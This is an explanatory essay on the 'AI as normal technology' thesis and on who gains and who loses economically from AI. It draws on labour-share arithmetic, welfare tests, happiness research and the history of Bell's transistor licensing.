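# AI as an Ordinary Technology: Who Gains and Who Loses When the Profits Are Concentrated

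## What it means to call AI an ordinary technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things which used to take human thought, such as translating a contract or writing a computer program. Some researchers expect it to surpass people at almost everything, perhaps within a few years. Others expect a powerful tool, like electricity or the internet, that takes decades to spread through the economy and stays under human control. This second position is the ordinary-technology view. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

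Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI to electricity concerns how fast AI will change the economy and whether people will stay in charge of it. How people will divide the gains is a separate question, so the comparison doesn't settle whether to worry less about who becomes rich and powerful because of AI. It may still sound reassuring, because rich countries wired nearly every home and few people there worry about who owns the power stations. Discussing how the gains from AI will be divided requires a few terms from economics.

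### Income, wealth, power and the labour share

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. These began with electric light and later included refrigerators and computers. Zip fasteners are also used everywhere, but they aren't a general-purpose technology because they have led to little beyond better zips.

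Income is a flow, the money somebody receives over a period, such as a nurse's yearly salary or a landlord's monthly rent. Wealth is a stock, the value of what somebody owns at a given moment minus what they owe. A family with a house worth $300,000 and a mortgage of $200,000 has $100,000 of wealth in the house. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. A newly qualified surgeon may earn a high salary but owe more than they own, while the founder of a company may draw a tiny salary and hold shares worth billions.

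The labour share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as pay. Most of the rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of firms, land, buildings and machines. Suppose a country has an income of $100 billion and its workers get $60 billion of it, a labour share of 60%. If a new technology raises the country's income to $150 billion and workers get $75 billion, their pay rises by 25% but the labour share falls to 50%, because the owners' income grows by 87.5%, from $40 billion to $75 billion.

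Narayanan and Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". By that measure, people today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, who had much the same bodies and brains but lacked the tools. The definition suits their purpose of asking whether AI systems might acquire too much power, but it treats humanity as a single party. People who worry about concentrated power usually mean some people's ability to get their way with others. An employer who can change a worker's shifts at a day's notice has this kind of power, as does a company that can shut a shop out of the only payment system its customers use. Humanity's power over nature can grow while power over other people becomes concentrated in fewer hands. Income and wealth can also become concentrated, meaning that a few people or firms hold a large part of the total, though not necessarily at the same pace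 as power.

### The thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor present "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They regard present-day AI as a tool, not a humanlike mind. For the foreseeable future, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations in control even of systems far more advanced than today's. They argue that people should keep that control, and think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They offer this view as the median of the outcomes they consider possible, and decline to attach probabilities.

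A reader can accept the description and doubt the prediction, but the prediction is harder to separate from the prescription. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025 to clear up misreadings, calls the view as much a prescription as a prediction, since human choices could still bring about radically different futures. This is honest, but it makes the view awkward to test. If firms and governments hand control to AI systems, the prediction fails, but Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that nobody took their advice. Some of their narrower claims are easier to check, such as the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events.

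The guide also notes that the case for slow economic change and the case for keeping AI under control rest on largely different reasons, so someone can be persuaded by one and not the other. The question of who gains and who loses depends mostly on the economic case.

### Four stages between a capability and its effects

Scholars of older technologies distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. With electricity, invention meant discovering the principles of electromagnetism. Innovation meant designing appliances, since nobody uses electricity directly. Diffusion happened as people slowly adopted the appliances and rearranged their lives and workplaces around them. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor divide this process into four stages: capabilities, products, early adoption and structural adaptation.

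Narayanan illustrated the stages with software in a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Models, the trained programs at the core of AI systems, became better at writing code, which is a gain in capability. Programmers felt the benefit once companies built coding agents, products that let a model write and correct code on a programmer's behalf. Early adoption began with "vibe coding", where the user describes a program in ordinary words and more or less accepts the result. Serious developers moved on to stricter methods when that proved a poor way to make dependable software. In structural adaptation, the industry itself would change. Narayanan thinks this has barely started even in software, and he can only guess that every team might have custom programs and that much of the work might move from software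 companies to the firms that use the programs.

Each stage has its own obstacles, and the main one between capabilities and products is reliability. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars also improved through trial and error, but they took more than two decades because their makers couldn't let them learn by crashing. To try to measure the gap between capability and reliability directly, Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. By reliability they meant whether a system succeeds every time on the same task, still works when conditions change a little, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can undo. If a system completes the same 70% of tasks every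 time, a firm can hand it those tasks, but the firm can hand very little to a system that fails unpredictably three times in ten on everything.

Early in a technology's adoption, people often have access to it well before they use it much. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly reports that in August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures are too old to measure AI use in late 2026.

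The guide concedes that one barrier that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies doesn't slow AI. A household that wanted the internet in the 1990s had to save up for a computer and then put up with slow connections and few websites, so people learned to use it gradually. A new AI capability, by contrast, reaches hundreds of millions of people the day a company releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and has made it feel dramatically faster, because people must keep deciding whether to use each new capability.

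Structural adaptation is the slowest stage, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely most heavily on evidence from factories to show this. Before electricity, a single massive steam engine drove the whole plant, and gears and belts carried its motion to the machines. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with electric power but left the rest of the factory as it was, and they gained very little. The real advantage of electricity was that wires could carry power anywhere, so each machine could have its own motor and stand where the work required it. To use this advantage, owners had to redesign the factory around the production line. They also had to hire and train people differently, because workers in the new plants had more freedom in how they did their jobs. Lessons from experiments in one industry did not always apply to the next.

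Factories took about 40 years to make this change. The economic historian Paul David, whose analysis Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that for nearly that long after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric power spread without a visible gain in the productivity figures. Inertia was part of the reason, but owners who refused to electrify an old building around its existing belts were often making a sound decision, because the savings were small until someone had worked out how to design a factory for electric power.

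This is good evidence for the claim about speed, though it is only one case. It also fits what Narayanan says about attempts to slot AI agents into existing jobs as "drop-in replacements" for workers. But the case doesn't show how the gains are shared, because the time a productivity gain takes to arrive doesn't determine who receives it. A gain that takes 40 years may go entirely to factory owners, or mostly to their workers, or to customers through lower prices.

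### Why deployment matters more than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim in the guide is that a long chain of events lies between a gain in AI capability and any effect on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. For example, the American company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared highly accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. The flaw was there from the beginning, but it endangered patients only once hospitals relied on the tool.

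If the causal claim is right, news about capabilities should change opinion less than it does. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when interest in their essay jumped after GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, disappointed many users. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so their argument never depended on progress stalling, and they don't think a breakthrough counts against it.

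The claim also affects how the gains are divided. If an AI system doubles what each of a firm's hundred clerks can do, the firm can keep all of them and serve twice as many customers, keep fifty and pay the savings to shareholders, or cut everyone's hours at the same pay. The technology is the same in each case. The outcome depends on who makes the decision and what the others can do about it, which in turn depends on things like the job market, union strength and the law. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the long chain gives individuals, organisations and governments many points of leverage, but a clerk does not have the same leverage as an employer.

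Share prices are an exception to the rule that effects wait for deployment, because they change as soon as investors expect profits. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), the AI company Anthropic was aiming in November 2026 for a valuation of $1.4 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Such a valuation rests largely on sales that a company has yet to make. Wealth can therefore concentrate well before the slow fourth stage, even if the productivity gains do not come that early.

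### What "normal" does not mean

The word "normal" has caused a good deal of trouble because it suggests to most people a much smaller change than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and said that he and Kapoor do not mean something like a hammer or a toothbrush. They expect that in the long run it could automate most cognitive tasks, much as engines took over most physical ones, leaving people to direct the machines as a crane operator directs a crane.

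Calling AI ordinary also doesn't mean that its effects are predictable. The guide points out that powerful technologies from the car to social media have had social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to change the world far faster and more radically than the guide does, wrote an essay on what AI would be like by 2026. According to the guide, his technical predictions were eerily accurate but his social ones largely were not, as he has conceded. That should worry anyone, in either camp, who hopes to predict the distribution of income from AI capabilities.

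A normal technology can still do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor use the Industrial Revolution as an example of a normal technology, and they note the harsh conditions, exploitation and inequality in its new cities as well as its achievements.

### The rival view, and where the two camps draw the line

The position that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose goes back at least to 1965, when, as Salvaggio recounts, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they call its product, which some hope for and others dread, superintelligence.

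Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave the idea its most widely read recent form in *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) summarised its forecast as AI agents becoming better than humans at virtually every task within two years. Others had similar expectations in late 2026. In *AI #195* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

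Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but denies that the rest follows from it. Even if an AI system designs its own successor, clinical trials still have to be run, and these can need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Commenting on a chart in which Anthropic tracked the automation of its own work, Narayanan predicted that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden change. People can hand a machine any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but they still have to do the work between those tasks, which is essential and hard to write down. He makes an exception for AI systems that improve themselves in a closed loop with no human step. People could lose control of that process, and he thinks it is sensible to regulate it. He and Kapoor have also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone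 achieves recursive self-improvement. Critics think it is already wrong, as *AI is not normal technology* argues.

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It centers on strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that can do virtually everything a top human can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, but that things will not be normal at all if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

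The reason for drawing the line there is largely economic. When a machine takes over a task today, the person who did it can usually switch to another, and the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. When weavers' children became clerks, for example, weaving machines could not take over the bookkeeping. Strong AGI would, by definition, learn new work at least as well as people do, including whatever tasks displaced workers turned to next.

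Each side signed with reservations. The *AI 2027* signatories suspect that AI will stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if machines master many jobs well before they master all of them. Three of them gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as the years by which they thought strong AGI was as likely as not. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe that a laboratory can produce strong AGI by enlarging its models. In their view, a system would have to learn from long contact with the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. If strong AGI comes gradually, they think their framework might remain useful along the way, but they consider the end point too distant to foresee or plan for. They thus accept that the ordinary-technology view applies only up to strong AGI, and until then workers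 as a group still have labor to sell.

### The authors' own list of harms

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI may cause large-scale harms even as a normal technology, including greater inequality, concentration of power, worse labour conditions and massive job losses in particular occupations. They argue that if AI is normal, these harms are far more important than the catastrophes others worry about. They reason that if AI is a tool, people and organisations will use it to advance their own interests, and it will amplify whatever imbalances a society already has. They name "extractive capitalistic practices that magnify inequalities" as the most common of the things that concern them.

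Their proposals fit the diagnosis. They want governments to redistribute the benefits of AI, compensate people who lose out to automation, strengthen social safety nets and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They also want to keep powerful AI widely available, as part of a broader policy of resilience. These proposals suggest that they don't expect the gains to spread without intervention. However, their analysis leaves out military AI, which is a gap because armed force is one of the oldest ways for a few people to hold power over many.

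In the ordinary-technology view, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow transformation that people can steer. Without a deliberate effort to prevent this, they expect some people to steer it to their own advantage, so the view does not predict that the gains will be shared fairly. They do not estimate how unequal the result would be or what would happen to the labour share, and nobody could derive an estimate from the four stages.

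## What counts as gaining or losing

Inequality can widen while everyone becomes richer, and people then disagree about whether those who fell behind have gained or lost. They often accept the same figures but measure different things. A claim that somebody gained from AI does not specify what they gained, compared with what, whether it counts if others gained far more, or whether "somebody" is a person, a household, a country or a generation.

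### Ten people and one machine

Suppose an economy has nine workers and one owner who each earn 10, so total output is 100. The owner brings in AI and output doubles to 200. The workers now earn 12 each, or 108 together, and the owner gets the other 92.

Every worker has gained in absolute terms, since each one's income has risen from 10 to 12 and buys a fifth more at unchanged prices. But the workers have lost in relative terms. Their combined share of income has fallen from 90% to 54%, and each worker used to earn as much as the owner but now earns less than a seventh as much. Average income has doubled to 20, although nobody in this economy earns that amount.

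### Compared with what?

The workers' gain of 2 is measured against the past, which serves as the baseline (the situation an outcome is compared with). This baseline is easy to check, but using it attributes to AI the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. If ordinary improvements would have raised everyone's income to 13 without AI, then AI left each worker 1 worse off, even though their pay rose. If a recession would otherwise have cut their pay to 8, AI left them 4 better off.

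The effect of AI is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so economists estimate it, for example by comparing similar towns that adopted a technology at different times. This method works well for local effects but badly for changes that reach all the towns at once, such as a shift in national prices.

Another possible baseline is a fair split. If fairness means equal shares, each worker should have 20 and is 8 short. The complaint is that somebody else received what the worker was owed, which can be true even if AI made no worker poorer. Whether equal shares are fair is a question of value that figures can't settle. But the comparison also relies on the factual assumption that output would still have reached 200 under an equal split. An owner who expected to keep only 20 might not have adopted AI, in which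 case each worker would have had 10 instead of 12.

### Land, and other things money doesn't capture

Besides income, people can gain or lose wealth, security, status or power. A translator who leaves a salaried job for better-paid contracts gains income but loses security. Someone who gets useful advice from a free chatbot gains consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it, while their income stays the same.

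Even the workers' extra income may buy less than it appears to. Suppose the ten people rent a fixed amount of land from an outside landlord, and each always spends the same fraction of their income on it. Their total spending on land doubles, so the rent per acre doubles. Each person gets land in proportion to their income, so each worker's share falls from 10% to 6% and the owner's rises to 46%.

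Whether the workers are still better off depends on the share of their income they spend on land. Under the standard formula for people who spend a fixed share of their income on each good, doubling the price of land multiplies the cost of living by 2 to the power of *s*, where *s* is the share spent on land. If that share is 20%, the workers' cost of living rises by about 15%, and the 20% raise leaves them roughly 4% better off. If it is 30%, their cost of living rises by about 23% and they end up poorer than before. The break-even share is about 26%.

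So the owner's new riches can hurt the workers even if none of them feels any envy. The Cornell economist Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that other people's spending often causes "large and tangible economic costs" as well as bad feelings. Frank (2005) gives a starker example from early human societies. Even in the worst famines there was always some food, and it went to people who had relatively more resources, while others often starved. This kind of harm only happens with things whose supply can't grow much, such as land near a city centre, so a rich owner doesn't price the workers out of software.

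Who gains and who loses can also depend on the unit measured. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, asks how the gains and losses from AI will fall across individuals, firms, industries and societies. A firm's gain always goes to people, such as its shareholders, staff or customers. If two of the nine workers are married and one loses their job while the other gets the raise, their household's income falls from 20 to 12. If the owner lives abroad, the workers' country gains 18 from an invention that added 100 to world output. A person who started work when factories began their slow switch to electricity could have retired without benefiting from the productivity gains that later raised her grandchildren's wages.

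### Pareto improvements and the Kaldor-Hicks test

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Going by income alone, AI is a Pareto improvement in the ten-person economy. It isn't one if the workers spend 30% of their income on land, or if their lower standing bothers them more than the extra 2 helps them. According to Harvard Magazine, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, who study how much people care about relative position, wonder whether it is ever possible to help someone without hurting others. It probably isn't possible with status, because one person can only move up a ranking if another moves down.

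Almost every real change hurts somebody, so a society that insisted on Pareto improvements would do very little. Economists therefore often use a weaker test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

Suppose output doubles as before, but each worker's pay falls from 10 to 8 and the owner takes 128. The workers have lost 18 in total and the owner has gained 118. The owner could give the workers 18 and still be 100 ahead, so the change passes the test. It passes even if the owner gives them nothing and their pay stays at 8, because the test requires only that compensation be possible.

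Hicks defended the test by arguing that if a society adopts every change that passes it, different people will win and lose each time, and nearly everyone will gain in the long run. That is reasonable for a long series of unrelated decisions, like where to build roads. It is much less convincing if the same people keep losing, as clerks would if one program after another took over their work. Paying compensation is also harder than calculating it, because governments have to find the losers and raise the money, and the taxes may discourage some of the investment that produced the gain. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to compensate people who lose to automation would make the hypothetical payment at least partly real.

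### Do people mind earning less than others?

The land example does not depend on how people feel. Whether people also mind having less than others, even when they lose nothing material, is an empirical question.

In a survey published in 1998, Solnick and Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. They could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose to be poorer in absolute terms but richer than their neighbours. Fewer than one in five made the equivalent choice about holiday time, so people seem to compare themselves with others much more on some things than on others. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the exercise in France with mostly consistent results. The choices were hypothetical,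 however, and some people may have taken the $50,000 out of concern about land rather than status, because they doubted that houses would cost the same in a world of people earning $200,000.

The economist Erzo Luttmer used real incomes in *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005). He matched survey answers from the same Americans in the late 1980s and early 1990s to average earnings where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with about as large a drop in happiness as an equal cut in a person's own income. Having two interviews with each person let Luttmer check that the pattern didn't simply come from unhappy people living in rich areas. If the nine workers were like this and compared themselves only with one another, their shared raise from 10 to 12 would make them no happier.

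In *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025) told randomly chosen mid-career Finns where their income ranked within one of several groups. Learning their rank strongly affected people's satisfaction with their income and had a weaker effect on their satisfaction with their lives. The effects were largest when the group was narrow, and weak and statistically insignificant when it was the whole country. A worker may well mind a colleague's raise more than a distant founder's extra billion, so it is risky to use research on neighbours as evidence about how people react to AI fortunes.

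Relative position can also mean either rank or distance. If the workers care only about rank, it makes no difference to them whether the owner earns 92 or 920. The University of Oxford's *Income rank predicts wellbeing worldwide but social capital can buffer its effects* reports that, in surveys of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries, income rank had a stronger relationship with well-being than absolute income did. The gap in well-being between people of lower and higher rank was close to one point on a scale from 0 to 10, about twice the gap between being unemployed and working full time.

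Rank explains people's behavior less well in the laboratory. In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), participants earned money by doing a task and could spend some of it on digital decals, which had no use except to be seen by their peers. Few spent just enough to beat a particular rival, as people who cared only about rank would have done. Participants' spending rose roughly one-for-one with their peers' average spending, and it was higher when they could see who had bought what. It remains unclear whether people care about the size of the gap or only about their rank, because buying decals is very different from judging one's whole life and the survey shows only a correlation.

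Nicolas Sommet, a social psychologist, and his team combined 168 studies of more than 11 million people and found that the average effect of economic inequality on well-being and mental health was equivalent to zero, as the University of Lausanne's *Meta analysis challenges link between economic inequality and mental health* reports. This appears to contradict all of the above. It is strong evidence that inequality doesn't make whole populations unhappy, but only weak evidence about whether individuals care where they stand. Every society has a top and a bottom, however far apart they are, so if people care about rank, greater inequality needn't change average well-being.

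### Does growth make people happier?

If people judge their income mainly against other people's, raising everyone's income should do little to make them happier. The economist Richard Easterlin found signs of this in 1974. At any given time, richer people are happier than poorer people, and richer countries are happier than poorer ones. But over the long run, countries whose economies grow faster don't seem to become happier any faster. Researchers call this the Easterlin paradox and have argued about it for half a century.

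Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, concluded that absolute income has a clear role in happiness and comparison a more limited one. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, extended the case with data covering 140 countries. They reasoned that if people compare themselves with their compatriots, income should matter much more within a country than between countries. They found that it mattered about equally within and between countries, and by a similar amount as countries grew over time, though the estimates over time were less precise. Satisfaction rose with the percentage change in income, so going from $500 to $600 a year went with the same rise as going from $50,000 to $60,000.

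Easterlin replied that his critics had confused short-term with long-term growth. Happiness drops in a recession and recovers along with incomes, so a series that begins in a slump will make growth look good for happiness. This matters most for the formerly communist countries, where many surveys began after the collapse and recorded only the recovery. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends setting 13 such countries apart and reports that long-run growth and happiness were not meaningfully related in data sets covering up to 123 countries.

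O'Connor adds that even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. This is a poor argument for the paradox, because that effect is larger than the effect of the same income difference between individuals, which nobody disputes. An extra percentage point of growth for a century makes a country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, estimate that a person 2.7 times as rich as another is only about 0.4 points happier, other things equal. O'Connor's better argument is that the long-run relationship is statistically insignificant in both developed and less developed countries.

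Oparina and colleagues take a position between the two camps. Using polls from 158 countries between 2009 and 2019, they found that growth went with rising happiness in low-income countries but not significantly in high-income ones. They acknowledge that eleven years is a short period for a dispute about the long run, and O'Connor disagrees that growth does more for happiness in poor countries. Still, both sets of results give little reason to assume that higher national income alone will make people in rich countries report being happier. O'Connor also cites research in which growth was more likely to go with rising happiness where income inequality was stable or falling, whereas in the ten-person economy inequality rises.

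The scale itself may also change. In 1959 Americans rated their lives at 6.58 out of 10 on average. In 1964 a new sample rated their lives at 6.81, but put their lives five years earlier at only 5.92. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, think people had become stricter graders because their idea of the best possible life had improved. To allow for bad memory, they asked other Americans to rate their lives twice, two weeks apart, and found that people remembered their earlier satisfaction as only 0.12 points lower than they had reported. After correcting for memory and stricter grading, they calculate that American well-being at least roughly doubled between 1959 and 2008, which removes the paradox.

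This assumes that memory is no worse over five years than over two weeks, although the rise remains even with much larger memory errors. Prati and Senik also concede that the same answers fit the older explanation, that people get used to what they have and feel no better. No study has established whether Americans gained a great deal that surveys did not detect, as Prati and Senik argue, or became richer without becoming happier.

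### Three people who may have gained

Suppose a nurse has $80,000 in a pension fund that keeps a tenth of its money in AI companies. If those shares rise by half, her savings grow by $4,000. She has gained wealth, but she can't spend it until she retires, and the shares may fall before then. If AI also lowers her pay by $1,000 a year, four years of lower pay cancel the gain. If her employer has instead promised her a pension based on her salary, she may gain nothing, because the rise in shares makes it cheaper for her employer to fund the pension without increasing what she receives. Headlines about how many people own shares don't distinguish these cases.

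A warehouse worker earns $40,000 and uses a free AI tool at home that he would pay $30 a month for. His pay doesn't change as the tool improves. Compared with last year, he is $360 better off if prices are steady, but with 3% inflation his pay buys about $1,200 less, so he has lost overall. Compared with a world without AI, he has lost if he would otherwise have got a $1,000 raise, and gained if his pay would have stalled anyway. If he also uses the tool at work and gets more done for the same wage, that benefit goes to his employer or its customers, so it shouldn't be counted as his gain.

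The hardest case is a citizen whose income rises from $30,000 to $36,000 while she loses influence over how her country is run. Asking how much money she would accept for her say in politics would put the gain and the loss on a single scale, but poor people would tend to accept less than rich people, so their say would appear to be worth less. The extra $6,000 may also be less secure than her old income, since the people who now make the decisions could take it away. Someone who values political influence mainly for what it brings might think she has gained if the money is safe, while someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves would say that no increase in income could make up for the loss.

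## Did earlier technologies spread their gains widely?

People who expect most of the world to gain from AI often point to earlier technologies. Very few people have grown rich from the transistor, the tiny electronic switch inside every computer chip, but billions own a phone that depends on it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has repeatedly compared AI to the transistor.

### The argument from the transistor

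Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* contains the argument in a few lines. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Economically, AI is like the transistor, a scientific discovery that scales well and ends up in almost every corner of the economy.
2. The transistor's gains spread very widely.
3. So AI's gains will spread very widely too.

Altman writes only that AI "may" turn out to be like the transistor "in some ways". He was firmer about the transistor's history at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, where he said its value had "sort of diffused throughout all of society" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). According to News From The States, many people compare AI to the internet instead. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman called the transistor his favourite historical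 analogy and said he didn't expect a single company to take the whole AI market.

But Altman also writes in the essay that technology doesn't seem to bring equality by itself, and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", which might call for early intervention. He suggests a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, though he thinks making AI as cheap as possible might achieve much of the same effect. He also expects many other goods to become cheaper but land to become more expensive, which is what hurt the workers in the ten-person economy. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that by August 2026 he was worried about a few powerful players controlling AI.

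Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without an explanation of why the transistor's gains spread. AI may well have a similar advantage if the reason was that transistors are small and cheap to make. But if the gains spread because a lawsuit frightened the transistor's owner, AI's gains would spread the same way only under similar pressure on its owners.

### How much do innovators keep?

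The best-known evidence for the second premise is a 2004 estimate by the Yale economist William Nordhaus that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Social value means everything society gains from an innovation, whoever receives it.

Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of innovation goes to innovators from figures for the American economy outside farming, since nobody can add up the value of every invention. An innovation lets a firm make the same thing at lower cost, and a firm without rivals can keep much of the saving as extra profit. Once rivals copy the innovation, competition pushes the price down by about as much as the cost fell. So if innovators keep much of the value they create, profits should rise noticeably when productivity grows faster. Nordhaus found that they rise only a little. He put the innovators' share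 at about 7% when an innovation is new, and judged that their extra profits then fade by about 20% a year. After ten years they keep less than 1% of the yearly benefit, while everyone else still benefits from the lower cost. Averaged over the life of the innovation, with later years counting for less, their share is about 2.2%.

An economist writing for Econlib (2004) couldn't follow how Nordhaus had reached 2.2% and doubted that the figure was firm, but didn't find it startling. The economist argued that corporate profits were only 10% or 15% of national output, and that much of this was an ordinary return on buildings and equipment, which left little that could be a reward for innovation.

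The innovators' share probably was low, but the estimate is weaker evidence of the public's gains than it seems. Productivity also grows because of university research, ideas from abroad and workers who find better ways to do things. No firm could have charged for most of that growth, so counting it makes the innovators' share look smaller. The figure is also an average over a whole economy, so it's a poor guide to what a single firm with a lasting monopoly can keep.

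The other 97.8% went to customers and other producers, so not all of it reached ordinary people. A bank that replaced its clerks with computers and kept the savings counts as one of those producers. Its shareholders gained, and the clerks may have lost. Customers gained roughly in proportion to what they spent, so rich customers gained more dollars than poor ones.

Nordhaus also used his method to test whether investors had valued the technology companies of the late 1990s correctly, as the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Who Gains from Innovation?* recounts. He supposed that productivity growth in the "new economy", which then made up about 5% of output, jumped from 5% to 15% a year. If entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the gains, their companies would be worth about $6 trillion more, close to the actual rise in share values between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2%, the same assumptions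 would justify an increase of only about $150 billion. Share prices then crashed. A soaring valuation is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep most of the value it creates, although founders who sell before prices fall still keep the money.

### A small share can be a vast fortune

Suppose AI one day creates $5 trillion of value a year and the companies behind it keep only 2.2%, or $110 billion. Everyone else gets the other $4.89 trillion. An investor who wants a 5% annual return would pay $2.2 trillion for the right to receive the companies' share every year, because 5% of $2.2 trillion is $110 billion.

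If a hundred founders and early investors own a quarter of these companies, they have $5.5 billion each on average. The $4.89 trillion, divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, is about $600 a year each, or about $12,000 a person when valued in the same way. Altman's second premise is then true of AI, since nearly all the gains have gone to the public, but the average member of the small group has gained more than 400,000 times as much as anyone else.

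Transistors have now produced a fortune on this scale, although Altman writes that we don't think much about transistor companies. In July 2025, Nvidia, which designs chips that contain billions of transistors, became the first company worth $4 trillion. It owed most of that value to demand from AI companies.

Whether such fortunes matter depends partly on whether people should measure their gains in absolute or relative terms, and partly on what the owners can do with the money. The 2.2% figure is not enough to answer either question.

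### Lower costs and lower prices

Altman's hope that cheap AI will spread the gains depends on both falling costs and competition. Suppose a device costs $10 to make, nobody will pay more than $20 for it, and each dollar off the price brings in one more buyer. With many competing makers, the price would be about $10, while a monopolist would make the most profit by charging $15.

Now a discovery cuts the cost to $1. The competing makers end up charging about $1, and buyers get the whole benefit. The monopolist's best price falls to $10.50, because it can profit from the extra customers, but buyers get only a third of the total gain and the monopolist gets the rest. These fractions depend on how many buyers we assume each dollar off the price brings in. Whatever that assumption, a better technology usually helps buyers even under monopoly, and it helps them much more when the seller has rivals.

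So far, AI prices have behaved more like the competitive case. Altman reports that the price of processing a given amount of text fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and its successor GPT-4o in mid-2024. The transistor also soon had dozens of makers, although a single company held all the main patents at first.

### Why Bell shared the transistor

Three physicists at Bell Laboratories built the first working transistor in 1947. The laboratory belonged to the Bell System, the group of companies around AT&T that ran nearly all of America's telephone network. Bell's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment. In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing Bell of shutting out competitors, partly by refusing to license its patents.

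In 1952, while the lawsuit was still going on, Bell offered its transistor patents to other companies on standard terms. Each company paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, which were 5% of the selling price of its transistors until Bell cut the rate to 2% in 1953. Bell also ran a nine-day course in April 1952 on how to make transistors. More than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended, and over 30 companies then bought licences. Sony, then a struggling young firm, bought one in 1953 and was soon selling millions of pocket radios. Jack Kilby, who learned about transistors on Bell's course, later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip.

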